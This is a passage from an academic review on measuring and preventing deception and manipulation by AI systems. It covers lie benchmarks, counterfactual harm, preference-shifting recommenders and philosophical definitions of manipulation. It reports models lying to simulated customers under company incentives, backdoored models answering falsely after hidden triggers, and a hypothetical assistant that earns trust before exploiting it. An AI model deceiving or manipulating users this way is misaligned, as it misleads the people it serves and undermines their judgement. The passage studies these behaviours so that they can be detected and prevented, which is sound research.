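If the edge cannot separate deceptive messages from honest ones, a designer might still detect deception and penalise it. The simplest measures assess only what a model says. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares a model's report of its work with a record of what it did, to find reports that materially mislead the user. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) counts false assertions and claims about abilities the model lacks, but not omissions or misleading emphasis, so it measures something closer to lying than to deception in Sobel's sense.

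Asking the model afterwards whether it said something false is not a reliable way to detect deception. In 2,768 of the conversations in *Inter-Agent Influence*, an agent admitted to a falsehood that the automatic check had not found. A second review found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of these cases.

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so other researchers first try to establish what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model about a proposition three times without pressure and treats the answers as its belief if they agree. It counts a statement as a lie if the model contradicts that belief when the prompt gives it a reason to.

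*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends this to customer service. A model first has to show that it knows, for example, that a customer is entitled to a refund. It then talks to a simulated customer while working for a company that would rather not pay. The eighteen models lied on average about 25 per cent of the time when they had only this incentive, and about 69 per cent when instructed to lie. With the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the conversations.

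That experiment also shows why counting lies is not enough to measure deception. A customer who checks the policy and catches the lie does not end up with a false belief. Among the eleven models that lied most, the customer's initial trust hardly affected how often they lied. But with only the incentive to lie, the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18 per cent with distrustful customers to 58 per cent with trusting ones.

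A model's statements about its beliefs may not show what it believed earlier. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that a language model's beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals and depend more on context. Shkolnikov told models to choose a number secretly and later asked which one they had chosen. Their answers were spread across all the options, because nothing in the conversation had yet fixed a choice. When the conversation contained a secret number, they almost always reported it correctly. He makes a similar objection to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which defines deception by what the model itself considers false. It compares a model's answer with its later answer to an easier question, but the later answer shows only what the model favours at that point.

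Reported beliefs can still help detect deception. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. Models often rated their ability to defend a deceptive answer higher than its likelihood of being correct. A low reported belief was a good sign of deception, especially when a prompt had asked for a falsehood. It was a weaker sign for some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, because these models reported high belief in their false answers.

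Abdulhai and colleagues measure the recipient's belief instead. They describe the world as a list of facts $\phi$, each either 0 or 1, and the listener's belief as a list $b$ of probabilities. After $n$ statements by the speaker, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b^{\,n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{\,0} \rVert_1\Big),$$

which is how much farther from the truth the listener has moved, per statement. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer starts out undecided, at 0.5. If two statements by the seller raise this to 0.9, the distance from the truth grows by 0.4 and the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the speaker has informed the listener.

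They compared the score with 20 people's ratings of 60 simulated conversations, in which models tried, for example, to sell a house or raise money for charity. The score's correlation with the ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. This suggests that people judge deception more by its effects than by whether statements are literally true. However, the listener was also a language model, so the score does not measure what a real buyer would have believed. In their formal model, the listener changes its beliefs only in response to what the speaker mentions, so a seller who does not correct an existing false belief gets a score of zero.

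Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score as a penalty in training. The resulting model's normalised score for misleading the buyer was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of a similar model. Its average success at the task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, although success varied widely between conversations for both models.

This penalty does not block any path. The seller can still profit by influencing the buyer, but the penalty applies when it moves the buyer's beliefs away from the truth. Where someone knows the facts and can estimate the recipient's beliefs, the penalty looks like a better remedy for deception than a path-specific objective, because it still allows honest persuasion.

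Designers wanted path-specific objectives mostly for things other than beliefs, such as tastes and political values, where nobody can say which state is correct. The recommender that shows everyone addictive content can do this without causing any false beliefs. Its users may know exactly what they are watching and that it was chosen to keep them watching.

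## The recipient's interests: influence that leaves a person worse off

The most direct complaint about a recommender that shows everyone addictive content is that its users would be better off without that content. With a causal definition of harm, a designer might be able to block only the paths along which influence hurts the recipient.

### Harm compared with a default action

The most widely accepted philosophical account says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula for structural causal models. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, but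 doctors prefer the first because the second kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

The formula compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$. Let $W$ be the recipient's utility, as distinct from the agent's utility $U$. If the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;W(\bar a,x,y^*)-W(a,x,y)\}.$$

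The sum covers every outcome $y^*$ that the default might have led to, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum keeps only the cases where the default would have been better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment. The first treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. The second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because one patient in ten is allergic to it but would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises only the patients' expected utility has no reason to prefer either.

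The same calculation works for the recommender if we assign a value to each outcome for its users. Suppose they gain 1 by watching something they like, lose 1 by watching addictive content, and gain nothing if the system makes no recommendation, which is the default. The helpful policy has a benefit of 1 and no harm, while the addictive policy has a harm of 1 and no benefit. Harm therefore distinguishes the two policies, but only because we have specified what is good for the users.

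Calculating harm also requires knowing how the same person would fare under two different actions, which no experiment can show. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit instead, which avoids underestimating harm. In the medical example, the share of patients harmed cannot exceed the share who would survive untreated or the share who die when treated, whichever is smaller. This limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so it no longer distinguishes them.

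### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility $d$, the level of welfare a person could reasonably expect. An action $x$ that leads to the outcome $o$ harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for them than the default, so $W(o) < d$.
2. There is an alternative action $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$, such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

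The first condition separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs and Batman does harm him. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a feature of their definition.

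Whether people see an adviser's silence as harmful can depend on the adviser's role. Suppose a chatbot on a bank's website has information that another bank offers a cheaper mortgage but doesn't mention it. Most people would say the chatbot failed to help the customer. If the customer had hired it as an independent broker, they would probably say it harmed the customer.

The second condition covers cases where the bad outcome would have happened anyway. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs even if Alice had refrained, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some variables to be held at their actual values. Eve did not steal the clubs, and if we hold that fixed, Bob would have kept them had Alice refrained.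 Richens and colleagues also conclude that Alice harmed Bob, but they do so by blocking the path from Alice's action to Eve's and measuring harm along the remaining path.

Applying their version of harm thus requires choosing which causal paths to count. Two examples with the same causal model show why this choice matters. In the first, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob only in the first. To get this result, Richens and colleagues ignore the path through Eve's behaviour in the theft and include it in the shooting.

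Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who can freely choose the paths can tailor the verdict, and they call for "a more principled analysis" of how to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that the paths and the default are part of the question, just as asking whether a drug works requires saying what it is compared with. This answer is reasonable for measuring harm, but it doesn't help a designer who hoped that a definition of harm would choose the paths.

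Beckers and colleagues' definition avoids the choice by searching through all the ways of holding variables fixed, but Richens and colleagues argue that this classifies too many actions as harmful. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to save him, and a second shoots the soldier because the officer does not try. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer harmed him.

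### A path-selection rule based on harm

Suppose we set these disputes aside and agree on $W$ and a default action. The natural rule measures how each path affects the recipient's utility and blocks the path if the effect is negative. For a path $g$, this effect is

$$\Delta_g(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[W_g(a,\bar a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[W_{\bar a}\big],$$

where $W_g(a,\bar a)$ is the recipient's utility when the influence of $a$ travels only along $g$ and everything else responds to $\bar a$. This is Pearl's path-specific effect again, applied to the recipient's utility instead of the agent's reward.

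We can apply the rule to the car dealer's assistant. Suppose a customer gains 1 by buying a sound car, loses 1 by buying a faulty one, and gains nothing by leaving without a car. If the assistant stays silent, the customer leaves without one. As before, half the cars are sound, and the assistant influences the customer only through the customer's belief.

| What the assistant does | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Effect along the path |
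|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calls every car sound | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calls only the faulty cars sound | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The path can help or harm the customer, depending on what the assistant says. Even for a fixed policy, the average effect can hide harm to some customers. An assistant that calls every car sound leaves customers no better or worse off on average, because those who buy sound cars gain as much as those who buy faulty ones lose. A rule would work better if it considered expected harm separately from the gains.

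The rule would still have to specify which policies count. If one harmful policy is enough to block a path, the rule blocks the assistant's only way of helping customers. It also blocks that path if the only policy that counts is the one ordinary training would produce, which says every car is in good condition. If a path is blocked only when every policy does harm, the rule never blocks anything, because the default policy does no harm compared with itself.

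The rule does work when every departure from the default affects people in the same direction. Suppose an app can send notifications at night, the default is to send none, and tired users scroll for longer. The app gains by keeping people awake. Any notification that affects sleep makes it worse, so blocking the path through sleep loses no useful influence. But even with that path blocked, the app may still send notifications at night because their content gets clicks, and its users will lose sleep as a side effect.

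Richens and colleagues point out that a path-specific objective does not penalize harm along the paths it leaves open. They suggest adding a penalty for harm, with a different weight for each path. For instance, an agent might be very averse to harming people directly but less averse to harm caused through others' actions.

### Why not put the recipient's utility in the reward?

The rule requires someone to specify the recipient's utility, and anyone who can do that could use it directly in training. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from an agent's utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. If we apply this to the assistant's sales, honesty scores 0.5 and saying every car is sound scores $1 - 0.5\lambda$. Honesty scores higher when $\lambda$ is greater than 1, and nobody has to block the path that honest reports depend on.

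Adding $W$ to the reward would not have quite the same effect. An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative has at least as high expected utility for the recipient and lower expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains after the change. To avoid this, the objective has to include what would have happened otherwise.

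Penalising harm can greatly reduce it with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using no drug as the default. A dose slightly below the one with the best average effect reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent.

A defender of path selection can reply that sorting paths may take less information than writing a reward. To write a reward, a designer has to specify how many clicks an hour of lost sleep is worth, but to sort paths, the designer only has to know that lost sleep is bad. The designer also doesn't need to rank all the states, only to judge whether each is better or worse than the default. Five states can be ranked in 120 ways without ties, but if one of them is the default, there are only 16 ways to label the other four as better or worse.

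The reply is less convincing when a path helps some people and hurts others. If notifications help nine users in ten and hurt the tenth, whether the average effect is positive or negative depends on the size of the benefits and harms, so the designer still needs to know those sizes.

Testing whether influence leaves a person worse off also helps with only one of the problems that led Farquhar and colleagues to avoid writing a reward. When designers can't be trusted to rank states accurately, a rough judgement of better or worse may be enough. But designers who have no defensible way to rank political opinions can't say whether a new opinion is worse than the old one. They can still forbid the AI from influencing any opinions, but that rule isn't based on a judgement about harm.

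### Whose preferences count when preferences change?

Designers could let recipients judge what is good for them instead of imposing their own ranking, but influence can change the preferences people use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. If its training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, the assistant might have learned to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her. She could end up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

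Their model gives a person several possible cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and lets the AI system's actions move the person between them. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates this at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. The system should never show him this content according to his original preferences, but should always show it according to his later ones.

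The later Bob may count too, even though the influence created him. Suppose we replace the conspiracy content with exercise, which Bob dreads now but would enjoy once he was fit. Many people would then side with the later Bob, even if the numbers stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point, that a new story can make the influence seem desirable without any change in the mathematics. The formal model therefore doesn't always determine the right verdict, as the theft and the shooting also showed.

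They compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose preferences count.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock them in or make them unhappy later |
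| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they change just as they would have without the system | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows harmful influence and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose |
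| ParetoUD | All the preferences they could come to have | May allow only inaction |

A system that looked only one step ahead would protect Bob, since the conspiracy content takes longer than that to increase its reward. But looking one step ahead can encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and makes users trust the system less later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account but also gives the system more time to benefit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

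They class the method of Farquhar and colleagues with the natural shifts reward. Their example of a reluctant poet, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how such an objective can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He won't pursue it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and rate each further step at −10. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so an objective that uses his natural preferences rewards the assistant for making him a poet and keeping him one. The assistant gains nothing from changing his preferences, but they change as a result of what it does. Whether it has harmed him depends on whether we use his preferences from before or after he became a poet.

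Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between such selves. It considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", which means that

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a cognitive state, $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is expected utility by that state's reward function and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among these policies, it picks one that no other improves on for some state without being worse for another. A path-selection rule could borrow the idea and leave a path open only if every reachable version of the person would accept the influence along it.

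This would give a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. In Bob's case, the only policy acceptable to every version is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action is acceptable to all of them, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

### Measuring induced preference shifts

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimate how far a recommender would move users' preferences away from a course of development that the designers trust. One candidate for this course is how preferences would change if users saw random recommendations. This approach is more practical because it doesn't require designers to decide which preferences are good.

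The method first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, and uses it to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item they choose as another list $x_t$, so that the product $x_t^\top u_t$ is the value they get from the item. The distance from the trusted course is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

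Suppose a video is worth 0.9 to a user the recommender has shaped, but would have been worth only 0.4 to the same user on the trusted course. That step adds 0.5 to the distance. A change in the user's tastes adds nothing if it doesn't affect the value of what they watch.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only immediate engagement did so less strongly. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. The learned model predicted preferences almost as well as the simulation's true rules did. These results show that the method can detect and reduce shifts when users behave as the simulation assumes, but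 they do not show that the shifts it penalises are bad for anyone.

Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also applies to side effects. A recommender that shifts someone's preferences just by predicting them well is still penalized for how far those preferences move from the trusted course. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty also discourages harmless and welcome changes that depart from that course.

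Choosing the baseline still requires the judgement that the method was meant to avoid. In their survey of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues ask what designers should do if users would have become more polarised, or moved to the left or right, without the system. They also ask what "without the system" means. It could mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and each could lead the same person to different preferences.

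### Preferences about preferences

A person may welcome some changes in their preferences and resent others. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that both path-specific objectives and penalties for unnatural shifts fail because they ignore this. In their words, "Causal analysis alone won't cut it." Designers also need to know a user's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences.

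Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Someone else might dislike mushrooms but want to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually taught this person to enjoy mushrooms would change their preferences in a way they want, while one that held their preferences constant would leave them with a dislike they would rather lose. People can also care about how a change comes about. Someone might be glad to develop a taste for opera by going to performances but object if an app produced the same taste by other means. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation, and calls for a new field to study how AI systems change what people want.

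Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender which could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for consent before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. A user who had watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether this reflected a real preference or was an anomaly.

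Designers could rely on consent and let each user decide which paths of influence to leave open. They would then not need to rank anyone's preferences. But permission for a path covers every influence through it, and people usually agree to something narrower. A user who asks a news app to broaden their political views has not agreed to whatever content would change those views most profitably.

Ashton and Franklin identify another loophole. A recommender could change a user's meta-preferences and then change the user's preferences with their full approval. A designer could treat meta-preferences as delicate too, but people can also have preferences about their meta-preferences, so the problem may recur at the next level. Alternatively, the system could rely on the consent a user gave before using it. This would resemble the initial reward and could bind people to wishes they no longer have.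 Alice's clear advance instructions about fast food did not settle whether the assistant should obey her later request.

Asking people about their meta-preferences also depends on the company wanting to know the answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest in their survey that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that platforms could ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that platforms have a conflict of interest here, and that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical.

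### Tutors and organ donors

The maths tutor tests whether a rule still allows useful influence. In the same survey, Carroll and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system that orders a student's exercises to improve learning. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. Unlike a rule based on intention, a rule based on harm can leave the path through students' understanding open, because learning maths usually leaves people better off than they would be without tutoring.

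It is less clear who should judge whether the influence leaves a person worse off. Suppose a pupil who dislikes maths rates a term of exercises with a tutor at −5, but would rate it at 20 after coming to enjoy the subject. If every version of the pupil had to agree, the present one would veto the tutor. If the pupil would have gone on disliking maths without the tutor, the measure of induced shifts would count the difference of 25 as distance from the trusted course. One could instead use a parent's view of the pupil's interests. Beckers and colleagues allow something similar when they discuss whether a parent harms a child by refusing them ice cream.

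Even if people agree on who should judge the pupil's interests, the path through the pupil's beliefs can carry both good and bad influence. A tutor rewarded for exam results might explain why a method works. It might also convince the pupil that maths is about memorising tricks, which could raise the next score but make later courses harder. An adult student can consent to a tutor's influence, but we couldn't tell from that consent which of these the tutor was doing.

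Organ donation raises a different difficulty. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the default on a donor form can greatly increase registrations, because of inertia and the effort of choosing another option. Suppose 100 people leave the form as it is, and that if they thought about it, 70 would want to donate and 30 would not (invented numbers). Each person gains 1 if the form matches this considered wish and 0 if it doesn't.

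A form that registers people unless they opt out benefits 70 people and harms 30, compared with a form that registers only those who opt in. If the opt-out form is the baseline, switching to the opt-in form harms the 70 and benefits the 30. Neither baseline is free of influence, because both forms rely on inertia. A form that required everyone to answer would avoid this, but it would force a decision on people who would rather not think about it.

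On these figures, the rule would let the designer register people by default, since the net effect is a gain of 40. Some people would still object that the form bypasses deliberation, even for the 70 who get what they would have chosen. We can include this objection by subtracting an amount $c$ from the welfare of each person whom the form registers through inertia. The net effect is then $40 - 100c$, which is negative if $c$ is more than 0.4. The verdict then depends on how bad it is to influence people without engaging their reason, which we cannot work out from their other interests.

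## Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Many philosophers think that to manipulate people is to influence them in a way that bypasses their capacity to weigh reasons, whether or not it misleads them or leaves them worse off. For example, a donor form that registers people by default works best on those who never think about it. A rival view is that manipulators succeed by hiding what they are doing.

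### A definition about routes

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects what he calls the dominant view, that manipulators bypass or subvert reason. He describes the capacities involved as those that let people revise their beliefs logically, judge their options by their own values, adjust both when they learn something new, and act on what they think they have most reason to do.

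The view explains why influence can be objectionable even when it helps. Philosophers have debated nudges at length. These are small changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything, such as putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria. Robert Noggle observes in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) that a nudge's benefits to people do not settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

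Defining manipulation as bypassing reason helps with path selection because it identifies which arrows to block. Definitions based on intention, falsity or harm can judge a message or a policy without identifying those arrows. Suppose a graph contains a system's message, the recipient's considered judgement and the recipient's choice. The rule leaves open the path through the judgement and blocks any path that reaches the choice without it. Considered judgement then works like a resolving variable in the fairness literature, and the rule doesn't require ranking the choices. Under this rule, a tutor may explain why a method works, and a donor campaign may argue for donation but gets no credit for choices that result from inertia.

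One of Gorin's examples fits this scheme well. A 90-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive it, the doctor says that 10 per cent do not, and she decides it is too risky. The two statements contain the same information, so the wording must have changed her mind by some route other than her judgement of the facts. The designer of a medical chatbot could represent the wording as its own variable and block its arrow to the patient's choice, although the effects of wording and information are harder to separate in an ordinary message.

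Defenders of nudges reply that a doctor has to use some wording, and every wording pushes patients one way or the other. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. The inevitable bumping doesn't excuse the push. A path-specific objective makes the same distinction. If the default is a wording chosen at random, the chatbot's wording will still affect patients, but the chatbot gains nothing by choosing it for that effect.

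### A user who is not tempted

The recommender example allows a formal version of the view. If $D$ is the content and $X$ is the genre the user prefers, the user watches when

$$D = X \quad\text{or}\quad D = \text{addictive}.$$

Ward and colleagues' intervention makes the user immune to temptation by replacing this rule with $D = X$ alone, so the helpful policy still earns 1 and the addictive policy earns 0.

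A designer could score the system by how this untempted user would respond, though Ward and colleagues do not propose this as a training objective. The arrow from content to watching and the instrumental control incentive over watching would both remain, but the system could get the user to watch only by showing what the user likes. The helpful policy, which tied with three others for best under the original objective, would then be the only optimal one.

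The change matters more if addictive content earns more than helpful content. Suppose people watch addictive content for twice as long, so that each view is worth 2 instead of 1 (an invented figure). Ordinary training then favours the addictive policy, which scores 2 against the helpful policy's 1. Training on the untempted user favours the helpful policy, which scores 1 against 0, and the company earns half of what it could have.

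We can also write the same objective as a blocked edge. We replace the single variable for content with two features, whether it matches the user's preference and whether it is addictive, and block the edge from addictiveness to watching. The user then responds as if addictiveness had a fixed default value, whatever its actual value. If the default is ordinary content, the user's response depends only on the match. If the default is addictive content, the user watches everything and all policies score the same.

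In this model, no content both matches a user's preference and tempts them. Suppose the system could also show a drama lover a drama edited to be hard to switch off. An untempted user would watch it as readily as any other drama, so the objective doesn't favor either version. If the edited one is slightly cheaper to license, the system will show it, and real users will stay up late as a side effect.

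### Who decides how the untempted user responds

The modeller assumed that an untempted user watches only matching content. In practice, somebody would have to estimate how a user would behave without temptation, which nobody has observed, and the estimate can determine which policy is optimal. An untempted user might still sometimes choose the addictive content because it is a good way to relax. If this happens with probability $p$ and a view is worth 2, the addictive policy earns $2p$ and the helpful one earns 1, so the addictive policy is optimal whenever $p$ is above one half. A company that profits from the addictive policy has an interest in a high estimate of $p$.

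A principled estimate depends on what reason is for, and Gorin considers two accounts. On the narrow account, reason serves the ends a person already has. An untempted user would then watch whatever best fits their present preferences, which a designer can at least try to learn from data. On the wide account, reason guides people towards what there is good reason to do, whether or not they currently see that reason.

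Gorin argues that the narrow account misses some cases of manipulation. In his example, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James presents the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques accepts them after careful thought and kills himself. James has not interfered with Jacques's pursuit of his own ends, since Jacques acted consistently on his beliefs and values. We can say that James subverted Jacques's reason only if we say that Jacques was wrong about what would make life worth living.

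A designer can say much less than this about films or political opinions. A rule based on the wide account needs a view about which responses are correct, and preferences were treated as delicate because nobody could supply one.

A compromise is to use the person's own judgement as the standard. Noggle's Mistake Account suggests this approach. He proposed in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and he counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. A recommender could ask users each morning what they would like to watch that evening, which would give the designer an observable answer to treat as the untempted response. But people may choose documentaries in the morning that they would not enjoy at night, and the system would then learn to recommend what they aspire to watch rather than what they like.

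### Health warnings, trust and rules of thumb

The rule also depends on how literally we take "bypassing". Hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as films portray them, would bypass reason completely. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that requiring a complete bypass would wrongly exclude guilt trips, charm and nagging, because people who respond to them are still deliberating. Gorin makes the same point with a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters infer that he shares their values and vote accordingly, so his strategy depends on their ability to reason.

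A looser reading, which counts any influence that does not work by giving reasons as manipulation, is too broad. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets may tell smokers nothing new, but few people call them manipulative. Few would call dressing up for a job interview manipulative either, though it gives the employer hardly any evidence of what the applicant is normally like.

A health app might be rewarded when smokers quit. If the designer blocks every path that runs through fear, the app loses its incentive to exaggerate the danger, but also its incentive to show an accurate, frightening photograph. A defender of the photograph could argue that fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer and that the picture helps smokers feel a risk they already accept. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a doctor uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision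 that the patient's considered judgement supports. He thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong.

This reply avoids classifying the health warning as manipulation by counting some appeals to emotion as rational. But as Noggle notes, we still have to determine which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question we started with. A designer would have to decide how much fear is appropriate and block only the excess.

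Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises two further counterexamples. People usually accept what a credible source tells them without thinking it through. They also rely on rules of thumb, such as choosing the option they recognise, which is sensible when better options tend to be better known. Neither process involves conscious deliberation, but testimony is not normally manipulation, and nor is a prompt that triggers a sound rule of thumb. This objection is serious for an AI assistant because most of what users learn from it is testimony, and an objective that blocked this path would give the assistant no reason to inform them.

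The best answer is to drop the requirement of conscious thought and ask whether a person's trust responds to evidence. A user who would stop relying on an assistant after catching it in two errors is weighing its record, even without noticing. The rule can then leave the path through trust open, but a lie from a usually reliable assistant takes the same path. The user believes the lie for the same good reasons they would believe the truth, so a rule that allows testimony through this path also allows deception.

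### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin's strongest objection is that manipulators can rely entirely on good reasons. He imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months' time and prepares for it by giving the victim sensible advice and sound arguments until then. The would-be liar then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks a victim who found the plan in a diary could fairly complain of having been manipulated all along, even though all the influence had worked by giving the victim reasons to trust an adviser who was trustworthy throughout that period.

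A defender of the bypassing view could say that the plan was wicked but that nobody was manipulated, because the lie never came. I find this plausible as a claim about the word, but it does not help the designer. A shopping assistant might learn to give excellent advice for a year and then recommend whatever pays the highest commission. During that year, no path from its advice to the user bypasses the user's reason. The designer could treat trust as delicate, but that would also remove the assistant's ordinary incentive to earn trust by being useful.

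Some philosophers have responded by still connecting manipulation to reason but dropping the claim that it bypasses reason. According to the encyclopedia article, Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons to get them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This account covers more cases, but it classifies influence by how well the person ends up responding to reasons, and the same path can lead to a good or a bad response. Noggle adds that such accounts are hard to evaluate without knowing whether the reasons are moral or prudential, and whether they are objective or depend on what the person believes.

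### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, instead define manipulation by whether people are aware of the influence. On their account, manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

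The argument for defining manipulation as hidden influence starts from the observation that people are constantly influenced but don't feel constantly manipulated. A shopper who knows that a salesman earns commission can discount his praise of the product. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account, and the decision they reach is their own. If the influence is hidden, they can't do this, and they may later find that they acted for reasons they could not have recognised at the time.

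This account treats deception as one form of manipulation among several. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house can lie that a parent is about to visit, or play on the partner's guilt without saying anything false. The account also fits personalised systems well. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. If a company did, the teenager would see an ordinary advertisement and could not know why it had appeared at that moment.

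They use the same idea to judge which nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not, because it works openly and helps people think. Putting the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though they say the benefit may justify it.

In their post on reward hacking, Ward, Everitt and colleagues also mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They connect it to path-specific objectives, which prevent manipulation in this sense by removing the intention to change users' preferences. This argument uses only the "intentional" part of the definition, and it is not obvious how covertness could help in choosing which path to block. A reader of the post objected that anything might appeal to someone's biases, so a recommender could not optimise against covert influence without relying on subjective judgements or social norms.

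### The disclosure test

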